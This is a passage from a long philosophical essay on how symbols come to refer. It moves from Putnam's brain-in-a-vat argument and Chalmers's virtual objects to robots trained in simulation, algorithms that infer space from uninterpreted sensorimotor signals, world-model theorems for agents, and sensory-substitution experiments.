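The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the opening premise states only a necessary condition for reference, and that even Searle, who rejects externalism, appears to accept it. The premise does seem hard to reconcile with Putnam's own claim that a causal theory of reference is just more theory. Sher, in *The model-theoretic argument*, thinks the vat argument and Putnam's argument about reinterpreting words needn't conflict in general, because the first opposes an extreme scepticism about the outside world, while the second supports a weaker scepticism about whether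 truth is correspondence with reality. She says that whether they conflict over reference depends on whether the access to the world that one denies is the same as the access that the other affirms. Lewis's distinction helps here. The brain's word fails to refer because it doesn't meet the causal condition, whatever the brain or Putnam believes about causes.

### Knowing what one's own words mean

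A brain in a vat could go through the same six steps and end with the sentence "I am not a brain in a vat", which would be true in its language even though it was in a vat. A reader who reaches the same sentence may therefore wonder which language he is speaking. To conclude that he is not in a real vat, he seems to need the further premise that his word "vat" refers to real vats, which a sceptic won't grant.

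Putnam's defenders reply that anyone can say "my word 'vat' refers to vats" and be right, since the sentence is true both in English and in the language of a brain in a vat. Thorpe (2018), in *Semantic self-knowledge and the vat argument*, argues that Putnam's reasoning can be used to answer the sceptic without begging the question about what its own sentences mean. But Kirk Ludwig, in *Brains in a Vat*, argues that Putnam's account, together with assumptions he makes along the way, implies that people can't know what they mean or think, and that fixing this problem undermines the case for his theory of reference.

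The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the difficulty as a dilemma for externalists in general. If people must investigate their surroundings to learn what they are thinking, they know their own minds much less well than they suppose. If they needn't, they can apparently work out by reasoning alone which surroundings they are *not* in. Both conclusions are hard to accept. The defenders' reply shows that the reader's sentence "I am not a brain in a vat" is true, but it doesn't remove the sceptic's worry about being in what an outsider would describe as a vat.

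Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, restates that worry in words to which Putnam's argument doesn't apply. "Water" and "brain" can refer to different things when duplicates in different surroundings use them, but he thinks words such as "friend" and "philosopher" can't. He uses words of the second sort to define being "envatted" as having a cognitive system that gets its inputs from a computer simulation of a world and sends its outputs to it. A brain that has always been in a vat could therefore think "I am envatted" and be right. This seems a good answer to Putnam's claim to have refuted the sceptic, but it doesn't challenge the first three steps, which are the only ones that bear on what the brain's word "cup" refers to. An engineer beside the vat can accept those steps without settling what her own words mean.

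The argument also doesn't apply to a brain that scientists removed from its body last night. Chalmers imagines someone who is connected to a simulation without noticing, and who then seems to fly to Las Vegas and gamble in a casino. The person's thought "I am in Las Vegas" is false, because it is about the real city and the person is in a laboratory in Tucson. "There is water in the oceans" is still true. The person's words still refer to things in the world where they have lived most of their life, so this brain, unlike Putnam's, could correctly think that it is in a vat. By the same reasoning, its word "cup" still refers to real cups, so it is wrong when it believes it is seeing one.

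### Chalmers on virtual cups

Putnam remarked in passing that a brain that has spent its whole life in a vat might be right about its surroundings. When it thinks "There is a tree in front of me", "tree" might refer to trees in the simulated image, to electronic impulses or to features of the program. Richard Rorty drew a similar conclusion from Donald Davidson's view that, in basic cases, beliefs are about their causes. Rorty suggested that the brain's remark about the date and its tofu lunch means something like "Now I am hooked up to sector 43762 of the hard drive."

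Chalmers agrees that most of the lifelong brain's beliefs are true, but he doesn't think a causal theory establishes this. Burning wood caused chemists to talk about phlogiston, a substance they thought fire released, but "phlogiston" refers to nothing. Someone who believes the brain is deluded can say that its word "cup" also has a cause but refers to nothing.

Chalmers's own argument starts by supposing that physicists discover three things about our world: computation underlies electrons and quarks, beings outside space and time created the physical world, and minds lie outside it but interact with it. People would be surprised, but they would still believe in cups. They would say that cups turned out to be made of bits, much as they turned out to be made of atoms. Chalmers then argues that a mind in a lifelong simulation is in this situation, because it interacts with a computation that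 somebody created and that produces everything it perceives.

In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep Neo's hairless body in a pod while he lives a simulated life. Chalmers says Neo is right when he thinks "I have hair", because his word "hair" refers to virtual hair, which is a real thing made of data inside the computer. Someone outside the simulation can also correctly say that virtual hair isn't hair, because "hair" means something different there. Chalmers answers the objection that the brain is alone in a dark room by saying that a mind's thoughts needn't be about its surroundings. If Descartes was right that minds are outside space, no sun shines on anyone's mind, but that wouldn't make a person wrong to think "I am out in the sun."

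Chalmers argues that a virtual cup can exist even if nobody can say which bits make it up, because ordinary chairs exist even though nobody can say which part of the quantum wavefunction makes up a chair. But this doesn't show why "cup" refers to the virtual cup and not to the stored image of it that the computer sends to the brain. This is the distality problem again, and it is no easier to solve for objects inside a computer.

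### Structure, causes and Newman

Chalmers, in *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism*, explains why virtual objects deserve the names that the brain gives them. He uses a method that Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and Lewis developed for removing theoretical terms from a theory. Take everything that a theory says about mass, and write it as T(mass). Then replace the word with a variable:

∃φ T(φ)

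A theory of mass can be restated as the claim that some property φ does everything the theory attributes to mass. For instance, φ makes things hard to accelerate and gives people the experience of heaviness when they lift something. Chalmers holds that "mass" means the property with this role, and that other physical words work similarly. If a computer simulates a world in enough detail, some property of its data has the role of mass for anyone inside, so claims such as "there is a two-kilogram object three metres from me" can be true there.

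Newman's objection applies directly. If T contains only logic, mathematics and words for experiences, any world with enough things in it has some property φ that makes the formula true. Chalmers accepts this and strengthens the formula by requiring the properties to be reasonably natural and to have the right causal and lawlike connections to one another and to experience.

This rules out the molecules in the engineer's desk as what the brain's symbols refer to. By Newman's method, she could pair them with the parts of the simulated world so that the two had the same structure. But sanding the desk would change nothing in the brain's experience, while deleting the data for the virtual cup would make the cup vanish from its view. The virtual cup has the right structure and also causes the brain's experience of it. So Chalmers's answer to Newman relies on more than structure. It assumes that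 the word "cause" already means causing, and someone who sides with Putnam will ask what gives it that meaning. Chalmers can give the same reply as Lewis.

On this account, a simulation is still distinct from the thing it simulates. The Empire State Building has a mass of 331 million kilograms, but a perfect simulation of it might run on a few grams of circuitry. Chalmers says that "mass" refers to whatever property plays the mass role *for the speaker*. When people outside the simulation say "mass", they refer to a property that the virtual building lacks.

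Many philosophers remain unconvinced. Hanley (2016) argues from the meaning of kind terms that the view does not resolve scepticism. Chalmers (2024), in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, answers Terry Horgan and Christopher Peacocke, who deny that objects in a lifelong simulation would be real. Space is his hardest case. The brain believes that a cup is half a metre in front of it, but nothing in the computer seems to be half a metre in front of anything. Chalmers thinks distance is whatever plays a certain role in how things move, interact and look, just as mass is whatever plays its own role. Jonathan Vogel objects that real distances have necessary properties that virtual distances lack. A programmer could enter a table of virtual distances in which the direct route from A to C is longer than the route through B, but three real points in ordinary space cannot be arranged that way.

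Chalmers concedes part of this. He thinks experience presents objects as located in a simple, absolute space that contains everything, and that this part of experience would be false in a simulation. But relativity suggests that it is false in the actual world too, where it can still be true that someone is six feet tall. This is a strong reply to the view that ordinary beliefs about distance require absolute space. It is a weaker reply to the view that they require *some* kind of real extension, which is compatible with relativity.

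### A robot that exists only in simulation

Suppose the controller of the robot arm has never had an arm. Engineers trained it in a simulator, with a virtual arm and a virtual camera. If E* is the state of the simulated table and f* is the rule by which the simulator computes the camera's numbers, the controller receives

S = f*(M, E*)

A good enough simulator produces the same numbers that a real table would. C becomes active in front of virtual cups, and the virtual gripper closes on virtual handles.

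On Chalmers's principles, C refers to virtual cups, at least if the controller can refer to anything. His arguments mostly concern beings who have experiences, but he counts the larger objects in a simulation as real even if it covers only a single room and leaves out atoms.

Harnad denies that such a controller's symbols are grounded. Harnad (1993), in *Artificial Life*, compares simulated minds with a simulated furnace, which isn't hot, and a simulated solar system, in which nothing moves. He calls simulations "symbolic oracles" because people can use them to predict what real things will do. Harnad (2000), in *Re: Chalmers on Computation*, an email discussion, considers a robot in a virtual world rich enough to ground its basic symbols. He answers that this is "straight back to T2", the purely verbal test, because the virtual world is just more symbols. He adds that virtual Chicago is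 "squiggle-squoggle" and that a virtual plane will never reach the real city.

Chalmers can accept nearly all of this, since he also says that a simulated building has no great mass in the programmer's world. The virtual cup remains in dispute. Harnad is right that only an interpreter would call that region of memory a *cup*, but it is also a physical state of a machine, and it changes the controller's signals whether or not anyone interprets it. Harnad's argument therefore shows that C has no direct connection to real cups, but not that C is connected to nothing outside the controller.

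The simulated robot also differs from Putnam's brain because engineers measured real cups and built the virtual ones to match, so a causal chain runs from real cups to C. Putnam ruled out such a connection by supposing that the vat came about by chance. One could think of virtual cups as elaborate pictures of cups, and a child who has seen elephants only in picture books can still think about elephants. The comparison is imperfect, because the child knows what pictures are for, while the controller treats virtual cups as things to pick up.

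### Moving the controller into a real body

The engineers disconnect the controller from the simulator and connect it to a real camera and arm that use the same signal format, without changing anything inside the controller. When someone puts a real cup on the table, C becomes active and the gripper closes on the handle.

*Harnad responds* discusses a proposal of this kind by David Powers. Harnad accepts that a simulation could in principle provide a complete blueprint for a real robot, but he denies that building one would be "just a matter of" unplugging the virtual robot and plugging it in again. Even if it worked, only the real robot would be grounded: "Virtual grounding is not grounding". So for Harnad, grounding comes with the new body, provided that the whole robot can deal with cups and talk about them as people do.

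In *Re: Turing Test*, Harnad (2000) replies to someone who imagines removing a successful robot's sensors and limbs and connecting the rest to a simulation. Harnad says that removing those parts removes the grounding and leaves only code. By contrast, Chalmers's gambler goes on thinking about the real Las Vegas after losing contact with it. Harnad can reply that the gambler still has a living brain, which isn't just a program. But if the robot's code still contains detectors formed by years of handling real cups, it is hard to see why that history should stop mattering as soon as the robot is disconnected. Harnad needs his further claim that nobody is "left in there", which is more about minds than about reference.

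If history does matter, Chalmers's reasoning about the gambler suggests that C still refers to virtual cups in the morning. Its first response to a real cup would then be a mistake, even though the robot picks the cup up perfectly. Philosophers have studied when a term's reference changes. Gareth Evans (1973) described a nurse who accidentally swaps two newborn babies after their mothers have named them. Nobody finds out, and "Jack" comes to refer to the man everyone knows by that name, although the mother who raised him gave it to the other baby. Evans proposed that a name generally refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it.

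Tyler Burge (1988) considered someone who moves between Earth and Twin Earth without noticing. On the first day on Twin Earth, the traveller's "water" still refers to H₂O, so calling the local liquid "water" is an error. After years of drinking and discussing the local liquid, the traveller's thoughts gradually come to be about that liquid instead of H₂O, or about both, and the traveller can't feel the change. Paul Boghossian (1989) used such cases to question whether people always know what they are thinking.

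Neither idea gives a clear date for the change in what the robot's symbol C refers to. If the controller practised on ten million virtual cups and now handles a thousand real ones a day, the real ones will outnumber the virtual ones only after about 27 years. Evans didn't mean that one should simply count cups, though. On his view, C's reference might never change if the controller has stopped learning, because it would then gain no information from real cups.

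Function-based theories give a different result. Training gave C its function because C led to successful grips on virtual cups. If the engineers keep the controller because it also picks up real cups, that success helps explain why C is still there, and C acquires a function concerning real cups. This could happen within a day, although the point at which it happens is as vague as in Dennett's example of a vending machine moved to Panama.

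A simpler possibility is that C never referred specifically to virtual cups. "Water" differs in reference between Oscar and Toscar because people use it for a kind of stuff with a hidden nature that chemists can discover. Nothing in the controller corresponds to an interest in what cups are made of. C might therefore mean something like "graspable object with a handle", which could be as neutral between virtual and real things as Chalmers takes "philosopher" to be. C would then have applied to real cups before the controller met any. Bickhard's theory similarly implies that C carries the same expectation before and after the move, that reaching and closing the gripper will produce a certain signal. After the move, the real table makes that expectation true or false. For a controller this simple, describing C's content in terms of gripping seems better than saying that C refers only to virtual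 cups, since nothing in the controller's behaviour would ever reveal that restriction.

### The positions side by side

Several entries in this table extend a theory beyond the cases that its author discussed.

| Position | Brain always in a vat | Brain envatted last night | Simulated controller | Same controller in a real body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam | Not real cups; perhaps something in the computer | Real cups | Not real cups, unless the engineers provide a link | Real cups, once there is a suitable causal link |
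| Chalmers | Virtual cups | Real cups | Virtual cups | Virtual cups at first, unless C is neutral |
| Harnad | No grounding in real cups | Open, since a brain is more than a program | Nothing | Real cups, if the whole robot is capable enough |
| Millikan | Whatever its past successes depended on | Real cups | Virtual cups | Real cups, once success with them keeps C in use |
| Bickhard | Whatever supports the expected interactions | The same | The same | The same, now on a real table |
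| Horgan | The same basic content as an ordinary person's, but mostly false | The same | Nothing, without experience | Nothing, without experience |

Some of these disagreements are about facts, not just word choice. Harnad and Horgan differ from the others partly over whether a program could have a mind or experiences. Chalmers and Vogel disagree about whether a simulation has all the structure that ordinary beliefs about space require. Engineers can test whether a controller trained on virtual cups can pick up real ones without further learning.

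Two people could agree about everything that ever caused the symbol C, how training shaped it and what the gripper will do next, and still disagree about when C starts to refer to real cups. They would be disagreeing about whether "refer" should be defined by a symbol's origins, its present causes or the conditions for its success. The choice still matters for explanation. Explaining why the robot grips a real mug successfully requires knowing how C is related to the things now on the table. If the robot squeezes too gently because virtual cups were lighter, the explanation is its training in the simulator.

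## What an agent can work out from signals it cannot interpret

The engineers who moved the controller from a simulated table to a real one knew which table was which, but the controller had only its signals and no information about what they stood for. The individual numbers mean nothing by themselves. However, any invertible recoding preserves which numbers are the same and which differ, and that pattern can reveal something about the world that produces them. The clearest results concern space.

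### Changes that movement can undo

In *Science and Hypothesis*, the mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how people get the idea of three-dimensional space, since no single sensation contains it. The image on the retina is flat, and muscular sensations vary in as many independent ways as a person has muscles. He concluded that people get the idea from the laws by which their sensations follow one another.

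If a red ball in front of someone turns blue, her visual impressions change. They also change if the ball rolls to the left, and she can't tell from the impressions alone which change is a new colour and which is a new place. But she can bring back the old impressions after the ball rolls by stepping to the left herself, while no step she takes will make a blue ball look red. Poincaré calls a change a displacement if the observer's own movement can correct it. Alexander Terekhov and O'Regan, in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, call such changes compensable.

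On this account, a rolling ball and a sliding book can undergo the same displacement although they look nothing alike, because the observer can correct for both with the same movement. Locating an object means representing the movements that would reach it. A being that had never moved couldn't form the idea of space, since it would have no reason to separate changes of place from changes of colour. Poincaré adds that the being must be able to tell its voluntary movements from changes it didn't cause. People can do this using muscular sensations, and the robot's computer can use its record of the motor signals it sent.

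### One light, one sensor, one motor

The idea is easiest to follow on a line. A light stands at position e, and a motor slides a light sensor to position m. Let the reading be

S = 1 / (1 + (m − e)²)

The computer is not given this formula or told that there is a line. With the sensor at 1 and the light at 3, the reading is 0.2. If the light moves to 4, the reading falls to 0.1, and a motor command that moves the sensor to 2 restores the reading to 0.2. Moving the sensor by the same amount as the light always restores the reading, because S depends only on m − e.

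The computer can now count. Its motor changes the reading in one independent way, and so does the light. Both act on the same single number, so together they span one dimension:

shared dimensions = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1

The shared dimension is the agent's space, which is a line.

With one sensor, though, this result is almost automatic, because any two ways of changing a single number overlap. If the light dims to half its brightness, the reading also falls to 0.1, and the sensor can restore it by moving to about 1.2 units from the light. The agent would then count dimming as a displacement. A second sensor, fixed one unit behind the first, prevents this. The two readings start at 0.2 and 0.1. Moving the pair of sensors can restore both readings after the light has moved, but no position restores both after the light has dimmed. The rates at which the two readings change show why:

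- moving the sensors towards the light: (0.16, 0.06)
- moving the light away: (−0.16, −0.06)
- dimming the light: (−0.20, −0.10)

Moving the sensors and moving the light have exactly opposite effects on the signals, so both effects lie along one direction, while dimming the light changes the signals along another. The sensors' movement contributes one dimension and the light contributes two. Together they span two dimensions, so the shared part has 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. Space still has one dimension, and brightness isn't part of it.

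If the interface instead sends the sum and the difference of the two readings, the rates become (0.22, 0.10), (−0.22, −0.10) and (−0.30, −0.10). All the numbers have changed, but the rates for the two kinds of movement are still opposites and those for dimming still point in a different direction from both, so the count is the same.

### A rat's head with scrambled wiring

Philipona and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Recall that S = f(M, E), where M is the motor signals and E the state of the environment. Let T be any one-to-one transformation that replaces each pair (M, E) with another pair without changing the signals:

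f(T(M, E)) = f(M, E)

On the line, one such T adds the same amount to m and e. An invertible recoding keeps equal readings equal and different ones different, so exactly the same transformations leave the recoded signals unchanged. Philipona and colleagues also prove the converse, that two interfaces with the same set of such transformations differ only by an invertible recoding. The set therefore captures everything about the law linking motor and sensor signals that doesn't depend on the code.

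An algorithm can't observe these transformations directly. They involve E, to which it has no access, and by definition they produce no change in the signals. But some of them consist of a movement of the body and a separate change in the environment that cancel each other out. In that case each of the two, taken alone, must change the signals in the same direction, with opposite sign. So the algorithm can proceed in three steps:

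1. While the environment is still, send varied motor signals and record the directions in which the sensor signals change.
2. Hold the motor signals constant while the environment moves, and record the directions again.
3. Compute which directions the two sets have in common.

They tried this on a simulated rat's head. Each of its two eyes had 40 light-sensitive cells, each ear had one loudness sensor, and there were eight whiskers, for 90 sensors in all. A random matrix blended their signals into 300 inputs, so an input could mix sight, sound and touch. A second random matrix turned the algorithm's 300 motor outputs into 16 control quantities. Six of these set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had five more, three for its direction, one for the pupil and one for the eyelids. The environment consisted of nine light sources.

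The algorithm found 14 dimensions of change from the body. It didn't find 16, because opening the pupil and opening the eyelids both just let more light into the eye. It found 27 from the environment, since nine lights can each move in three dimensions. Finally it put the 14 and the 27 vectors together and found that these 41 vectors span only 35 dimensions:

shared dimensions = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6

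| | Changes from the body | Changes from the lights |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 14 | 27 |
| Shared | 6: the whole head moves or turns | 6: all the lights move or turn together |
| Not shared | 8: turning the eyes (6), letting in more or less light (2) | 21: changes in how the lights are arranged |

A rigid body can move in six independent ways in three-dimensional space (three shifts and three rotations). In a flat world, it could move in only three (two shifts and one rotation). The algorithm also computed motor commands for the six shared directions, and these moved the whole head rigidly, whereas random commands had moved the head, eyes and eyelids without coordination.

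The program reached this result without any information about eyes, ears or space. In a companion paper, *Is there something out there?*, Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal suggest that the perceived structure of reality, including the notions of body, object and space, might come from the brain's effort to describe, with few parameters, how its inputs depend on its outputs.

The result requires that the signals vary smoothly with movement and that different states of the environment produce different signals while the body is still. In the experiment, the lights moved but never dimmed. The procedure also needs one period when nothing outside moves and another when the body keeps still. The experimenters arranged both. A real animal can keep still when it chooses, but it would have to work out when its surroundings are still.

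The simulation was also far from identifying objects such as cups. At that stage the algorithm couldn't tell shifts from rotations, which would require comparing the effects of movements in different orders. Two shifts lead to the same place in either order, but turning and then stepping forward leads somewhere different from stepping forward and then turning. Philipona and colleagues report early success with this approach and describe recovering objects as their ultimate goal.

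An agent can learn something about objects by counting dimensions. If four of the nine lights were fixed to a cup, they could move only together, with six dimensions of movement instead of twelve. The environment's total would fall from 27 to 21, and the agent could infer that something outside moves in a constrained way. But it couldn't tell from the number alone which signals come from the cup.

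### The same displacement in a different scene

Philipona and colleagues' method finds which small changes an agent can cancel by moving. Terekhov and O'Regan wanted an agent that could also recognise the same displacement in different things. Their simulated agent has a square retina that carries nine light sensors and slides around inside a tray-like body. Eight further sensors measure the retina's position, but in distorted units that the agent can't convert into distances.

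The agent scans a scene of 200 lights and stores the light readings for each position signal. Then it jumps to a new place, scans again, and looks for position signals at which all nine light readings match earlier ones. Each match pairs an old position signal with a new one, and these pairs form a function, φ. For example, φ might pair the signal for the left edge of the tray with the signal for its centre. An outside observer could see that φ describes how far the agent jumped. The agent has no such description, but it can discover that a given jump always produces the same φ, whatever lights are in view and wherever the jump begins.

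After learning 8,281 of these functions, the agent could recognise that a circle and a star had made the same displacement, tell a shifted circle from a stretched one, and tell that a path of several jumps led to the same relative position as a single jump. In pilot runs that included stretched scenes, non-rigid changes produced less than 3% as many matches as rigid ones, so the agent could have discarded them by counting matches.

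How such an agent can move determines which properties it treats as spatial. Its retina can slide but can't rotate, so it treats position as spatial and orientation as some other property, like colour. Alban Laflaquière, O'Regan, Terekhov and colleagues, in *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2018), simulated a retina that could also rotate. It sat at the tip of a robot arm with more joints than it needed, so many joint settings put the retina in the same place at the same angle. Such settings give the same readings as each other in any scene, and in a rich enough environment only these settings do. By grouping them, the agent obtained a space with the shape of a plane combined with a circle, where the plane corresponds to the retina's position and the circle to its orientation.

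### Learning a body from 29 unlabelled numbers

Robot builders are interested in a practical version of the problem because they would like a new robot to work out its own wiring. In *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors*, Pierce and Kuipers (1997) gave a learning program control of a simulated robot in a six-by-four-metre room. The program received 29 numbers and sent two, but it wasn't told what any of them represented or that one sensor was broken. The first 24 inputs came from a ring of distance sensors, including the broken one, which was stuck at 0.2. The next input was the battery voltage, and the last four came from a compass. The two outputs drove the robot's left and right treads.

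The program starts by sending random motor signals and comparing its sensors. It averages the difference between each pair of sensors over time and compares how often each sensor's readings fall in each range of values. Neighbouring distance sensors usually face the same wall, so their readings are similar, while the battery reading varies independently. The program uses these comparisons to group the sensors and work out how they are laid out. It then learns what its motor signals do, builds routines for following paths, and represents the continuous room as a finite set of views and actions that it can use as a map.

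This agent learns much more that is useful for navigation than the rat's head does, but its method depends more on how the sensor signals are coded. Shuffling the 29 numbers would not affect the comparisons, but if someone blended them, as Philipona and colleagues did with theirs, neighbouring sensors would no longer give similar readings and the grouping would fail. The method also relied on the robot stopping immediately when its motor signals were zero, on its sensors having no noise, and on nothing else in the room moving. In *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues later described this as a solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem and set out to extend it to physical robots.

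### What watching leaves open

All these agents move. An agent that only watches faces a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose the robot's camera signals depend on two hidden factors, the position of the cup, x, and the brightness of the lamp, y. In suitable units, each varies independently along the same bell curve. Now define two other quantities:

u = (x + y)/√2

v = (x − y)/√2

These are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Because x = (u + v)/√2 and y = (u − v)/√2, any formula that yields the signals from x and y can be rewritten to yield the same signals from u and v. A network that learned u and v would therefore fit all possible recordings as well as one that learned x and y, although each of its factors would mix cup and lamp. In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved more generally that unsupervised learning can't separate the true factors without built-in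 assumptions about the method or the data.

Acting can help the agent choose between these variables. If the robot nudges the cup and leaves the lamp alone, x changes by 1 while u and v both change by about 0.7. An agent that assumes its actions usually alter one factor at a time then has a reason to prefer x to u and v. That assumption will sometimes be false, for instance when the arm casts a shadow.

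Acting can also reveal which of two things causes the other. Suppose a switch and a lamp are both on or both off 90% of the time. The switch might control the lamp, or a light-sensitive mechanism might control the switch, and a record of their states fits either arrangement. If the robot flips the switch itself and the lamp follows, the switch controls the lamp. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use interventions like this to show what an agent must have learned if it makes near-optimal decisions after any of a large set of interventions on its environment. For almost all decision problems of the type they study, the agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success. To find the model's probabilities, they mix two interventions in varying proportions and note the proportion at which the agent's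 best decision changes.

Their proof covers tasks such as classification, in which the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It also starts from a list of variables that someone can intervene on, such as "switch up" and "lamp on". The robot would have to find such variables in the 300,000 numbers from its camera before the result could apply to it.

### When a capable agent must contain a model

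Several theorems since 2025 concern agents that do affect their surroundings. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can't become good at many long tasks without learning how its environment works. They did this by showing how to extract a model of the environment from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pushing a cup moves it to the shelf's edge with probability 0.7. The robot will push the cup ten times, and it must first choose action L or R. If it chooses L, it succeeds if at most k pushes move the cup to the edge. If it chooses R, it succeeds if more than k do. With k = 6, the chance of success is 35% for L and 65% for R, so a perfect agent picks R. With k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it picks L. The switch between 6 and 7 shows, without anyone looking inside the robot, that its choices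 reflect a probability of about 0.7.

Real agents make mistakes. If an agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, for goals with up to n steps, then the error in the extracted probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this error bound is about 0.07. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even though nothing can be learned about the probabilities from its choices.

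The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model for planning, and Richens and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about what the agent *knows*. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. That assumption matters most for the robot, which receives only signals and so doesn't observe the state if "state" means where the cup is. If "state" means the signals instead, then the extracted model predicts signals, not the cup's position.

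Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumption. Even if every state produces the same observation, so that the agent is in effect blind, its choices must still encode the true probabilities, because the goals are defined in terms of the hidden states. If someone asks the blind robot to bet on how often a push will move the cup to the edge, it needs the right probability to bet well, even though it will never find out whether it won. Cifuentes points out that an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the underlying world if the goals were defined only in terms of observations. The link to the hidden states therefore comes from whoever sets and scores the goals, and this theorem can't explain how an agent's own symbols acquire such a link.

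Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states the tests in terms of what the agent will observe, which fits the robot better. Suppose the robot saw someone either fill a cup or leave it empty, and a lid now hides the inside. The robot has to bet on whether its weight sensor will give a high reading when it lifts the cup. The probability of a high reading is 0.9 if it saw the cup filled and 0.1 if it saw the cup left empty. If its memory is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way in both, so it wins only half the time, instead of 90%, when filled and empty cups are equally common. An agent that does well on average must therefore store the two histories differently in memory.

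In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for environments that look alike but require different actions, such as a dry table and a slippery one. They add that an agent can keep two environments apart in memory without having a model of either. We can work out from the robot's memory how each table responds to a push only if that memory also predicts the value of extra goals that test each possible next step. A theorem in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) requires less of the agent but yields only a partial model, which covers the results of actions open to the agent.

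Nayebi also shows that if two agents with different codes do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither stores distinctions that the tests don't require, an invertible recoding turns one agent's memory into the other's. So C in one robot may correspond exactly to a state in another that looks quite different. But the two memories share a way of sorting *histories of signals*. Nayebi notes that different hidden dynamics can produce identical observable behaviour on all tests up to a given length, and an agent tested only up to that length needn't distinguish them.

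### Which world is the map a map of?

Newman objected that almost any world contains some relation with any given structure. The count of six is more informative than the claim that such a relation exists, because the count could have come out as three. It describes the process that produces the rat's signals, not just some relation among things outside. Still, quite different processes could produce the same structure.

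Terekhov and O'Regan describe an agent that can't move through space. It has one hair cell that vibrates in response to sound, and it can change the pitch at which the cell responds most by adjusting the cell's stiffness. When a note rises, the agent can restore the cell's earlier reading by retuning it. The changes the agent can undo are therefore changes of pitch, and the function φ that it learns for a single note also works for chords. By the standards of the earlier simulations, the agent has discovered a one-dimensional space in which chords are objects that keep their form as they move up and down the scale.

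They call this a false notion of space, and they suggest that people's impression of space might be an oversimplification produced by their perceptual systems. The example shows that signals can have this structure without a real space behind them, but it gives no evidence that people are in the same situation as the hair cell.

Suppose the agent with the hair cell and an agent that slides along a line have the same inner state, which an engineer might label "three steps further along". The state goes with a musical interval for the first agent and with a distance for the second. Nothing in either agent's structure shows which of these it is, so if the two states refer to different things, the difference must come from what each is causally connected to. A defender of Bickhard's theory could say instead that the states have the same content, roughly "three more steps will restore the signal",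 and that this content is true in both worlds.

Poincaré's own example of an ambiguous world is less of a problem for reference. He imagines beings inside a sphere that is hottest at the centre and at absolute zero on its surface. Everything shrinks as it cools, including the beings and their steps. They can therefore never reach the surface, and they take their world to be infinite. If light also bends in a suitable way, all their observations fit a non-Euclidean geometry in which solid bodies keep their size. A visitor could describe the same observations with Euclid's geometry and shrinking bodies. Poincaré thought that experience could show which geometry was more convenient but not which was true. But both descriptions are of the same world and the same objects, so a being's symbol for a cup could refer to that cup whichever geometry the being used.

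An agent with more senses and more ways to act can better narrow down which worlds fit its signals. If the agent with the hair cell also had a whisker and wheels, rolling towards a whistling kettle would change its signals in ways that no retuning could reproduce.

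## Evidence from people and animals with new, restored or rewired senses

Researchers have given people and animals unfamiliar signals by sending information from a camera to the skin, restoring sight, or rerouting nerves. The results bear on three explanations of how signals come to present things outside the body. Signals might do this because of where they arrive on the skin or in the brain, because of their structure, or because the perceiver can act and find out how the signals change in response.

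### A camera connected to the skin

In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues in San Francisco fitted the back of a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of small vibrators. Each one buzzed when its part of a television camera's picture was bright. Active Archives' *A vision substitution system* reproduces part of the team's 1969 report on six blind people who trained extensively with the device. These participants said, without being asked, that the information seemed "to come from in front of the camera" and not from their backs.

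*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) describes tests on 25 people blind from birth, five who had lost their sight later in childhood, and more than 50 sighted people. Seven of those blind from birth each had over 40 hours of experience with the device and practised on about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. They often needed up to 15 minutes to identify a new object, but often only ten seconds by the fifth time it appeared. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another.

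In one test, people had to say whether a shape was a circle, a square or a triangle.

| Could they move the camera? | Did anyone correct their mistakes? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Near chance after 60 trials |
| No | Yes | 60% correct after 54 trials, in about 6 seconds |
| Yes | Yes | 100% correct in the third set of 18 trials, in 1 second or less |

Correction and movement both helped, so the near-chance score doesn't measure the effect of a fixed camera alone. Movement mattered less for some tasks after practice. Six experienced blind users of the vibrators and six sighted people looking at a screen judged whether stripes were vertical or horizontal. Together they made one mistake in 480 answers, and neither group moved the camera much. But the blind users all scanned a checkerboard with the camera to judge which way it sloped. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 97%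 for the sighted group.

People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it. Some ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever made the pattern on their back expand. Nothing had come closer, so they seem to have mistaken the pattern for an approaching object. This is good evidence that signals from the skin can present more than what touches it.

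### One light sensor and one vibrator

The grid of vibrators preserved the layout of the camera's picture, which might explain why people could use it. Lenay and Steiner, in *Beyond the internalism/externalism debate*, describe a device without this layout. The user holds one light sensor connected to one vibrator, which is either on or off. After moving their arm and hand for several minutes, blind people and blindfolded sighted people can point to a light and say roughly how far away it is.

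They can do this because the position of the arm supplies what the vibrator doesn't. Suppose the light is straight ahead of the user's shoulder. The arm has length b and points to the right at an angle a from straight ahead. The user turns the hand inwards until the vibrator comes on, and the hand then points to the left at an angle c from straight ahead. In a simplified form of Lenay and Steiner's formula, the distance to the light is

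L = b cos a + (b sin a) / tan c

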